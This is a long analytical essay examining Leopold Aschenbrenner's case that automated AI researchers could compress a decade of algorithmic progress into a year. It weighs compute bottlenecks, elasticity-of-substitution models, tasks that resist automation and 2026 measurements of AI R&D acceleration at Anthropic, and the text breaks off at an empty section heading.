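# Aschenbrenner on the bottlenecks that might slow an intelligence explosion

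## The argument for an intelligence explosion and the brakes Aschenbrenner considers

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical burst of AI progress in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to produce better AI systems, which then do the research even better. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. In one version, called a software intelligence explosion, better algorithms alone drive the process while the stock of chips stays the same.

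In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that AI systems able to do AI research would compress ten years of algorithmic progress into about one, quickly leading to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control such systems. Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* that he was not disinterested, since he had founded an AI investment firm. The essay became the thesis of his hedge fund, which nearly collapsed in July 2026, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*. By November he was telling investors to expect superintelligence in 2028, according to Dina (2026) in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*.

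### Counting in factors of ten

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, five OOMs are a factor of 100,000, and half an OOM is a factor of about three.

The computation used to train leading models grew by about half an order of magnitude a year for a decade and a half, mostly because companies spent more on chips. Algorithmic efficiency, or how little computation it takes to reach a given level of capability, improved at about the same rate. Aschenbrenner's best data for this come from ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Between 2012 and 2021, researchers cut the computation needed for a given score roughly threefold each year, or a hundredfold every four years. Estimates for language models suggest a similar rate but are less certain, because the leading labs have stopped publishing their gains.

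Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A lab that doubles its chips and halves the computation its methods need quadruples its effective compute.

Aschenbrenner adds to this the gains from "unhobbling", his term for removing a limitation that keeps a model from using abilities it already has. Early chatbots had to answer a maths problem immediately, without working through it. He estimates that letting them write out the steps helped more on such problems than a tenfold increase in effective compute would have. Giving a model tools and a procedure for using them helped even more on some tests. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could fix about 2 percent of the real software problems in one benchmark on its own, and 14 to 23 percent inside a system that let it work as an agent.

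Aschenbrenner illustrates five orders of magnitude (OOMs) with the step from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4, which he estimates at 4.5 to 6 OOMs of effective compute and compares to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. Only one or two of those OOMs came from algorithms, but in a software intelligence explosion all five would have to come from algorithms.

### A hundred million researchers

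The essay's second part, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, begins when an AI system can do the whole job of a human AI researcher. Aschenbrenner thought it "strikingly plausible" that this would happen by 2027. A researcher reads papers, thinks of a question, codes an experiment, interprets the result and starts again, none of which requires robots or a wet laboratory. Some of the field's largest advances were also very simple. The residual connection, for example, amounts to computing f(x) + x where earlier networks computed f(x).

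How many automated researchers could a lab run? Aschenbrenner works it out from prices. He expects fleets of tens of millions of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, by 2027. He counts them in units of the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020 that rents for about a dollar an hour. A version of GPT-4 then on sale cost about three cents per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens. He writes only "10s of millions" of chips, but 30 million is the number that makes his sum come out:

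- 30 million GPUs × $1 per hour × 33,000 tokens per dollar ≈ 1 trillion tokens per hour.
- A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 tokens per hour.
- 1 trillion ÷ 6,000 ≈ 167 million people thinking around the clock, which he rounds to 200 million.

Keeping half the chips for experiments leaves 100 million, though that split reserves no chips for paying customers. Aschenbrenner says the exact numbers "don't matter that much" and offers the calculation as a plausibility check, but its inputs vary widely in quality.

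The chip supply is the safest of Aschenbrenner's assumptions. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centered AI, put the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The H100 is a later Nvidia chip, roughly three times as fast as an A100, so the world already has more than the equivalent of the 30 million A100s he needs, though a single lab does not. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 5 million A100s. But OpenAI's computing power had quadrupled in each of the previous two years, and at that pace it would pass the equivalent of 30 million A100s early in 2027.

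Aschenbrenner also assumes that the number of tokens per dollar stays constant, because GPT-4 cost about as much at its release as the far weaker GPT-3 had. This assumption looks cautious so far. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing came to support about 1.8 times as much agent work.

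The figure of 6,000 tokens an hour is shaky because it treats a token from a model as equal to a token of human thought, and relies on a guess about inner monologue to set the human rate. When Epoch AI made a similar count for OpenAI in October 2025, its researchers tried two other exchange rates. One assumes people think at 380 words a minute, or about 30,000 tokens an hour. The other is based on how many tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks set by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. Here are the results of applying those rates to Aschenbrenner's trillion tokens an hour, with half the chips kept for experiments.

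| Tokens per hour of human work | Where the rate comes from | Automated researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | Aschenbrenner: inner monologue | about 83 million |
| 30,000 | Epoch AI: speed of thought | about 17 million |
| 100,000 | Epoch AI: GPT-5 on software tasks, low end | 5 million |
| 1,000,000 | Epoch AI: GPT-5 on software tasks, high end | 500,000 |

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million, counting only tasks that AI could already do. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain gives only 100,000. More recently, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, found that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable current models. That range roughly matches Aschenbrenner's figure, but it covers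 the whole industry's chips, and an agent is not necessarily a competent researcher.

A lab could also run fewer copies of a model at higher speed. Aschenbrenner uses a rule from the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, under which a lab can replace k³ parallel copies of a model with one copy that runs k² times as fast. With k = 5, one copy at 25 times the speed replaces 125 copies. It does a fifth of the total work, but each project finishes much sooner. Starting from 100 million copies at five times human speed, Aschenbrenner gets about a million copies at a hundred times human speed. He seems to count the initial speed twice, since the 100 million were already human-equivalents, and a stricter calculation gives about 160,000. He expects the automated researchers to gain back far more than that by making the models themselves faster.

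Millions of automated researchers might have trouble working together. *Situational Awareness Summarized*, a reader's digest of the essay, raises Brooks's Law, a rule in software engineering that adding people to a late project makes it later because they spend their time coordinating. Aschenbrenner counters that a lab would train one automated researcher and copy it, and that the copies could share what they know directly. This would remove the need to train each newcomer, but it would do less to keep millions of researchers from having the same idea at once.

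### From a million-fold effort to a ten-fold pace

Aschenbrenner estimates that a leading lab in 2024 had a few hundred people working on algorithms. A hundred million automated researchers would be several hundred thousand times as many, and because they would also work faster, he calls this a million-fold increase in research effort. He assumes it would make progress only ten times faster. Algorithmic progress would then rise from 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year to five, which is the decade's worth of progress in one year that his headline claim describes.

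The gap between a million and ten is Aschenbrenner's allowance for bottlenecks. He calls it "conservative if anything", but he does not derive the ten. *Situational Awareness Summarized* calls a decade of progress in one year "an oddly specific prediction" and asks why it would not be a century. The ten is best read as a lower bound that Aschenbrenner considers safe, because he expects automated researchers to get at least ten times as much out of the computation used for each experiment.

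How much the number of researchers matters depends on why a million-fold increase in effort would speed up progress only ten-fold. If each ten-fold increase in effort multiplies the pace by the same amount, that amount is about 1.5, and the pace grows as the sixth root of effort. The half a million automated researchers in the bottom row of the table are roughly a thousand times a lab's present staff, so they would speed up progress only about three-fold, and the decade of progress would take more than three years.

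But a fixed resource may limit how much the extra researchers can add. A bakery with one oven gains from a second baker and perhaps from a third, but a tenth would have no oven space left. Bakers and ovens are complements, which means that a shortage of one limits what more of the other can achieve. Two brands of flour are substitutes, since a baker who runs out of one can use the other.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Inputs are complements when it is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. At zero, they must be used in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If one input is held fixed, an elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on output, however much of the other input is added. At 1 or above there is no ceiling, though output may grow slowly.

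Aschenbrenner describes research effort and experiment compute, the computation a lab spends on testing ideas, as complementary. If the elasticity of substitution between them is well below 1, half a million researchers and 80 million may face about the same limit on the pace of progress, and he is right that the exact number hardly matters. His ten-fold claim then requires that limit to be at least ten times the present pace.

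### Five objections and a verdict

Aschenbrenner considers five reasons why the explosion might be slow, or might not happen.

1. Limited compute. Ideas need testing, and a million-fold increase in researchers brings no new chips. He thinks this the most important bottleneck, and it is the one that rules out a million-fold acceleration. His answer is that automated researchers would choose and run their experiments far better than people do.
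2. Complementarities and the long tail. If AI takes over 70 percent of a job, the remaining 30 percent soon sets the pace, and the last tenth of a researcher's work may be especially hard to automate. He expects this to cost a couple of years. *Situational Awareness Summarized* calls that "more of a gut-level guess", and he offers no calculation for it.
3. Inherent limits to algorithms. Another five OOMs of efficiency might be impossible. He grants that a limit exists: 25 OOMs would mean training a model like GPT-4 with fewer than about ten arithmetic operations. Five seem feasible to him because the last decade delivered that many and current methods are still crude. Llama 3, a Meta model of the time, spent as much computation on predicting the word "and" as on the answer to a hard question.
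4. Ideas so hard to find that automation merely sustains the pace. As the easy discoveries run out, each further gain takes more work, and 100 million researchers might be just enough to keep progress where it is. Aschenbrenner accepts the premise. But labs sustained their past progress with a far smaller growth in staff, and he thinks it would be a strange coincidence if the new effort exactly matched the new difficulty.
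5. Diminishing returns that make the explosion fizzle. Progress might leap ahead and then die down as discoveries become harder. He reads the evidence as favouring continued acceleration, and adds that even without it the one-time jump in research effort should carry progress through a good number of OOMs.

He also appeals to biology when discussing inherent limits, noting that people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that AI models need. This comparison only partly supports him. Epoch AI uses a figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain, which comes to about 10²⁴ operations over thirty years. The training runs he expected by the end of 2027, two to three OOMs above GPT-4's, would use roughly 10²⁷ to 10²⁸. The brain is therefore evidence for three or four OOMs of room for efficiency gains at human level. The figure for the brain is very uncertain, and the calculation leaves out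 whatever evolution contributed before birth. There is no reason to think the brain is the most efficient design possible, but the case for a fifth OOM rests more on the trend than on biology.

Aschenbrenner concludes that an overnight explosion is implausible and that the explosion may start a year or two later than the simple story suggests. Once AI researchers are fully automated, he expects the step to vastly superhuman AI to take a year, or "at most just a few years", though he thinks a few months is possible. If automating the last tenth of the researchers' job took a long time, the explosion would start later, but he thinks it would still be fast.

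## Limited compute for experiments

Aschenbrenner admits that automated researchers with no new chips to test their ideas on might end up "sitting around waiting for their jobs to finish". His ten-fold pace therefore depends on how much more they could get out of each chip than people do.

### Ten times more from the same chips

Most AI research starts with small experiments. Researchers train a series of small models, plot how performance improves with more computation, and extend the curve, called a scaling law, to the size they care about. This lets them use small tests in place of large ones. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, originally took only eight GPUs and a few days to train. The size of a small experiment also keeps growing. Aschenbrenner expected that within four years a lab's training cluster could do the equivalent of 100,000 GPT-4 runs in a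 year. With 100 million automated researchers, though, that would be one run a year for every thousand of them.

He expects further savings from care and intuition. Labs waste compute on buggy code and on experiments that teach them little, whereas a thousand automated researchers could spend the equivalent of a month checking one experiment before starting it. Colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding such waste would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. To illustrate intuition, he describes a supervisor who kept turning down an intern's proposed experiments because he could already predict the results. An AI trained to predict the outcomes of millions of experiments might do this far better, and might stop a bad training run after the first 1 percent.

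Efficiency gains also allow more experiments. If the automated researchers learn to train the same model with a tenth of the computation, they can run ten times as many tests at that level of capability. Aschenbrenner adds that they could skip much of the large-scale testing that labs do to confirm small gains. They could also look for improvements that need no large training run, such as better reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards through trial and error.

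In March 2024, five current or former researchers at leading AI companies considered a similar case in interviews for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They imagined that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each employee, giving the company 900 times the labour while its compute kept growing as usual. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, but they disagreed enormously about how much the copies could ease it.

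| Researcher | Speed-up from having no bugs | From better-designed experiments | From smaller experiments | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3× | 1.15× | 1.05× | 2–2.5× |
| 2 | 1.5–2× | less than from fixing bugs | more than from fixing bugs | 3.3× |
| 3 | 2–5× | 2–4× | 10× | 20× |
| 4 | 2–5× | 2–5× | "massively" faster | 2.5–3.3× |
| 5 | 1.05× | 1.1–1.15× | 1.15–1.2× | 5–10× |

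The first two columns cover roughly what Aschenbrenner's colleagues had in mind, although they measure time saved on experiments, not computation. Multiplying them gives a factor of between 4 and 25 for researchers 3 and 4, but only 1.2 to 1.5 for researchers 1 and 5. In the last column, which covers five or more years' worth of progress, only researcher 3's estimate is clearly above ten, although researcher 4 expected a tenfold pace for the first three years' worth. These are loose guesses, and researcher 5 expected no single source to save more than 20 percent, yet thought overall progress would be five to ten times faster.

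The interviews also give a specific reason to doubt the figure of three to ten. Large experiments lose little time to bugs, because researchers have usually caught the bugs in smaller experiments first. Perfect code would therefore help mainly with small experiments, which account for the least compute.

### Why academics add so little

Aschenbrenner credits the most compelling counterargument he has heard to his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, while the leading labs had perhaps a thousand people between them. Bradbury asks why the academics contribute so little to progress if more research effort would speed it up so dramatically. His explanation is that they don't have enough compute.

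Aschenbrenner disputes the headcount. He thinks academia has thousands of strong researchers, probably not many more than the labs. This weakens the objection, since a workforce of similar size is poor evidence about one a million times larger, but it gives no reason to think compute isn't the limit. He also says academics were working on the wrong things, since until recently most of them did not study language models at all. That is fair, but researchers choose topics they have the resources to study, so a shortage of compute may partly explain their choice.

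Aschenbrenner's best reply is that academics lack the labs' unpublished knowledge. They do not know which problems matter at the frontier, and they compare their ideas with badly tuned models, so nobody can tell whether the ideas help. Automated researchers inside a lab would have all that knowledge. He adds that they would think faster and read every paper, but this assumes that more thinking can make up for a lack of chips, which is the point in dispute.

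Academics may also contribute more than Bradbury allows. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out that OpenAI often draws on academic research, and that the residual connections in language models came largely from work on computer vision.

Aschenbrenner offers Google DeepMind as a counterexample, since it was rumoured to have far more experiment compute than OpenAI yet did not pull ahead. Even if the rumour was true, the example shows only that compute is not enough without the right people and ideas, as one would expect if compute complements them.

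### A ceiling on the pace

Economists often model two inputs with a constant-elasticity formula. With equal weights on compute and labour, it is:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute, L is research labour and Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, each as a multiple of its present level. The number ρ sets how easily labour replaces compute, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). Take a million times more labour, the same compute, and ρ = −0.3, which is an elasticity of 0.77:

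- The labour term is 1,000,000^(−0.3) ≈ 0.016, and the compute term stays at 1.
- Half of each adds up to 0.508.
- 0.508^(−3.33) ≈ 9.6, so progress is 9.6 times as fast as today.

More labour can only bring the 0.016 closer to zero, so the pace can never exceed 0.5^(−3.33), or about ten. The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities and for the thousand-fold increase in labour implied by the lowest count of automated researchers.

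| Elasticity | ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with 1,000,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.77 | −0.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

So Aschenbrenner's ten-fold claim needs an elasticity of about 0.77 or more. At 0.71 no number of researchers would be enough.

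Giving compute and labour equal weight favours Aschenbrenner's argument. If labs divide their budgets sensibly, the weight on compute should match its share of research spending, which Ho and Whitfill put at 59 to 75 percent. With a weight of two thirds on compute, a million times more labour makes research ten times faster only if the elasticity of substitution is about 0.87.

### Evidence from factories

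For the elasticity in AI research, Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* starts from economists' estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, AI research could reach at most about five times today's pace. Epoch AI concludes that an explosion driven by software alone would end before efficiency had improved ten-fold. It also concedes that the evidence is low-quality and that AI research could be unusual, with an elasticity of 1 or more.

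The formula alone does not support a fizzle that early, because it limits the pace of progress, not the total amount. At five times today's pace, a decade of progress would take two years, or longer as ideas get harder to find. That would refute Aschenbrenner's estimate of one year but still be very fast.

Tom Davidson replied to Epoch AI in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He notes that economists' estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 2 to 100. The estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital changed about two-fold, and he calls extrapolating them to a million-fold change "truly heroic". They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms learn to organise production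 around whatever they have plenty of. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise a lab in days or weeks.

Davidson also finds a ceiling below ten implausible, so he thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. But that judgment rests on intuition and conversations with researchers, and researchers disagree. With compute held fixed, the formula converts the overall estimates of Forethought's five interviewees into elasticities from about 0.5 to 0.93.

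A thought experiment meant to support the intuition compares three AI companies with the same total chip time. The ordinary company has 4,000 researchers, 10 million H100 chips and a year to work. The slow company has 800 mediocre researchers and 500 million chips, but only a week. It would presumably achieve far less, perhaps what the ordinary company does in a tenth of its year. The automated company has 200,000 superb researchers and fifty years, but only 200,000 chips. Its advantage over the ordinary company resembles the ordinary company's advantage over the slow one. Unless there is something special about the present level of human effort, the automated company should therefore beat the ordinary one by a similar margin, at least ten-fold.

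The natural reply is that today's research methods were developed for today's ratio of people to chips. The slow company would do badly because nobody there would know what to do with 625,000 chips each, and because a normal training run takes longer than a week. If it had always worked under those conditions, it would have built different tools and done much better, so the comparison exaggerates the value of thinking time. The present level may also be special after all. One of Forethought's interviewees said that experiments were already waiting for chips, which suggests that labs are closer to running out of compute than of ideas.

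Davidson has doubts about the bottleneck, but he gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone raises effective compute by five OOMs in under a year. That scenario is almost exactly Aschenbrenner's headline claim, so one of the people most sympathetic to the claim thinks it is probably false.

### Evidence from the labs' own spending

Davidson's most important argument is that research needs compute only to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. K then doubles in the formula, and at an elasticity of 0.71 the ceiling rises from 5.7 to 11. But this works only if the experiments can stay the same size. If a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the largest training run, and that run grows as fast as efficiency, the lab can't run any more experiments than before.

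Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested both possibilities on 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They examined how companies respond to prices. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that decade, so if computation and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have shifted strongly towards computation.

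Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Using raw compute, they got 2.58, which would make the two easy substitutes, so limited compute would not cap progress. They then counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computation got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as one would expect if researchers can't do without them. This time the elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, labour and large experiments are needed in fixed proportions, and adding labour alone would not speed up research.

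The second result is weaker than it looks. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the equation, so the nearly perfect fit is little evidence for the result. They warn that this estimate in particular "could be badly wrong".

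The first result has problems too. Adding the size of the largest models to the calculation completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. Calculating the price of compute differently also lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. An elasticity of 0.89 implies a ceiling, but one that would be high enough for Aschenbrenner's ten-fold pace even with the heavier weight on compute.

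Whitfill and Wu's model includes a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments to large ones, and they treat it as constant. Aschenbrenner argues that automated researchers would raise it.

### Gains that appear only at scale

The history of algorithmic progress shows how hard that might be. By a common estimate, language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested many of the improvements behind that figure on small models and found that together they increased efficiency less than ten-fold. They estimate that the improvements they did not test contribute less than another factor of ten at that scale.

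Most of the rest seems to come from two changes that matter more as models grow. One is the switch from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time, to the Transformer. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from 8-fold to 29-fold as performance improved, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the switch gave a gain of about 350-fold at 2023 training budgets. The other is a better balance between model size and the amount of data, which gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together, the two changes account for 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured in OOMs.

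Researchers at a lab with a fixed stock of chips might therefore overlook the best ideas, because small tests understate their value, and gains that grow with scale would stop growing. However, this is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the history stops at 2023.

The same experiments also offer Aschenbrenner some support. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage using only small models, by measuring how it changed with size. Automated researchers could do the same for every new idea. But they could also extrapolate wrongly, as Kaplan and colleagues did in 2020. Their scaling law gave the wrong balance between model size and data, partly because their models were too small, and Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it only in 2022. Aschenbrenner lists the correction among his examples of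 easy breakthroughs, describing it as fixing "an implementation bug".

Some ideas may give no useful signal when tested in a small model. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of training on human feedback, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. If the model size needed to test such ideas stays fixed, Aschenbrenner can answer that a lab able to run thousands of GPT-4-sized tests can already test many of them. But if that size rises with each generation of models, the small experiments he relies on will always be too small to test these ideas.

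DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with limited access to advanced chips, is the closest thing to a real test. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.8 million GPU hours, while a large Llama model from Meta took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Better algorithms clearly made up for a lot of missing hardware. But the most effective ones were the kind that work best at scale, and the 2.8 million hours don't include the experiments DeepSeek needed to find them.

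Two years after Aschenbrenner's essay, the question is still open. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on compute mixed. An explosion from software alone looks impossible to them if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they think it is unclear whether experiments must do so. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, want AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, data and different uses of compute, which would replace Whitfill and Wu's assumed third with actual figures. Ho and Whitfill would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers to see how much the smaller budgets hold them back.

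### Training runs that take months

Some delays would remain even if chips were plentiful. Ho and Whitfill observe that infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a celebrated OpenAI researcher, could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. The constant-elasticity formula leaves out this waiting time.

The longest wait is for the final training run of a new model, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. A lab that needed each model to help design the next could complete at most four runs in a year. Aschenbrenner suggests two ways around this. The lab could do only a handful of runs and save up several OOMs of improvements for each, which he calls "kind of scary" because each model would be so much more capable than the last. Or it could use one of its five OOMs to train faster, leaving four for the year's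 gain in capability. With methods ten times as efficient, a three-month run would take about nine days.

Chan and colleagues mention a third way, which is to keep improving the same model after its main training run. They found no direct evidence of how much any of the three ways can achieve.

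## Research tasks that resist automation

Automated researchers might also have to wait for people, whose speed would soon limit progress even if they did only 30 percent of the work. Economists call a version of this problem Baumol's disease, after William Baumol, who studied industries where productivity barely grows. Aschenbrenner accepts the point and notes that automating 80 percent of the work people did in 1800 did not make growth explode, because everyone moved to the other 20 percent, which became the new bottleneck.

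The strictest version assumes that a project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. Suppose it takes 100 hours and AI does 70 of them instantly. People still need 30 hours for the rest, so the project finishes 3.3 times as fast. If AI does a share *a* of the work at *s* times human speed, the formula is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

- With 70 percent automated at ten times human speed, it gives 1 ÷ (0.30 + 0.07) ≈ 2.7.
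- With 70 percent automated and done instantly, it gives 1 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 3.3.
- With 90 percent automated and done instantly, it gives 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10.

However fast the AI becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1 divided by the share of research left to people. A lab that had automated 90 percent of its research would reach Aschenbrenner's ten-fold pace only if the AI's part took no time.

### Aschenbrenner's schedule

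Aschenbrenner replies that AI has to automate only AI research, which is a small part of the economy. The intelligence explosion could happen while people still get ordinary haircuts and robots are still clumsy. This answers the objection as it applies to the whole economy, but research also consists of many tasks, and he admits that some of them will probably resist automation for a while. AI might write better code than the best engineers and still need supervision because of blind spots elsewhere.

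Aschenbrenner sees an advantage in AI's uneven abilities. By the time AI matches people at its weakest skill, he argues, it will be far better than them at its strongest ones, so the first fully automated researchers will be superhuman programmers. He expects the period when AI can automate only some research tasks to last a few years at most, until labs remove some obvious limitation or train another generation of models.

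| Period | What AI can do | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | Most of an engineer's job, with blind spots | 1.5–2 times |
| 2027/28 | More than 90 percent of a researcher's job | 3 times or more |
| 2028/29 | All of it | 10 times or more, leading to superintelligence |

The speed-up in the top row is for "work", while the other two are for progress. People can work much faster without the models improving much faster.

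### Anthropic at about twice its old pace

The best check on the schedule so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

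The public evidence is a composite benchmark score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other labs' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic may also have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would exaggerate the change. METR saw more persuasive evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of it, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment.

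METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Another possible explanation is reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to these models. But the first of them came out in late 2024, well inside METR's baseline period, so they can't easily explain a change that began a year later.

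Some well-informed forecasters had expected a much smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

METR's figure can't be compared directly with Aschenbrenner's schedule, because his ten-fold pace refers to algorithms alone, while benchmark scores also rise when labs buy more chips. On his figures, chips and algorithms each contribute half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, or one OOM together. If the total doubles to two OOMs a year and chips still contribute half an OOM, algorithms must contribute one and a half, three times their old pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a similar calculation and settles on two to three times, to allow for doubt about how much of the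 speedup is due to AI.

The pace of algorithmic progress at Anthropic may already be close to what Aschenbrenner expected in 2027/28, but far less of the work is automated. His schedule has AI automating more than 90 percent of AI research and development at this pace. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* divided the company's AI research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August 2026, meaning that it needed only high-level supervision.

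Aschenbrenner expected that while people remained the bottleneck, even very good AI assistants would speed up progress only a little. If METR is right, such assistants speed it up more than he expected.

### Faster coding and faster progress

The largest figures from the labs are for code output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, although Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this overstates the gain in productivity. By November, Aschenbrenner was telling his investors that the figure had passed 45 times the 2024 level, though nobody thinks Anthropic's models are improving 45 times as fast.

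Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions, researchers who produce eight times as much code of the same quality get more than twice as much done. Colleagues at METR dispute this. Code written by AI may be wordier, and making code easier to produce encourages people to write things they would previously have skipped.

One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. But as Brinsa notes, preparing experiments faster doesn't shorten the wait for a training run, and a lab can try many more ideas without finding anything useful.

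Staff give widely varying answers when asked how much faster AI makes them work. Anthropic employees voting with emoji in informal Slack polls reported an average speed-up of about 12 times in October. Respondents to a broader survey by METR (2026) reported a median speed-up of three times, but said the value of their work had risen only by a factor of 1.4 to 2. The gap is presumably because AI is best at tasks that mattered less. METR (2026) had also found an earlier survey of Anthropic staff to be weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because people are bad at answering such questions.

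METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a controlled comparison, which is more trustworthy but narrower. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a small pilot that compared two AI models with each other, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without AI. Participants could also check their score as they worked, and AI is well suited to tasks with that kind of feedback.

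How much faster would researchers have to work for overall progress to double? Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. An algorithmic pace of two to three times then requires four to nine times the labour. She raises this to about ten, since faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Others get quite different numbers from different assumptions:

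- About 5 times, by the guess in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.
- About 8 times, by Redwood's reading of a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.
- About 40 times, by Anthropic's earlier estimate. It said that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the speed-up it then observed, which was about four-fold.

Cotra notes that her model's ten-fold figure is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in an emoji poll. The match is encouraging, but her model is simple, and METR treated the poll as very loose evidence.

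### What agents still get wrong

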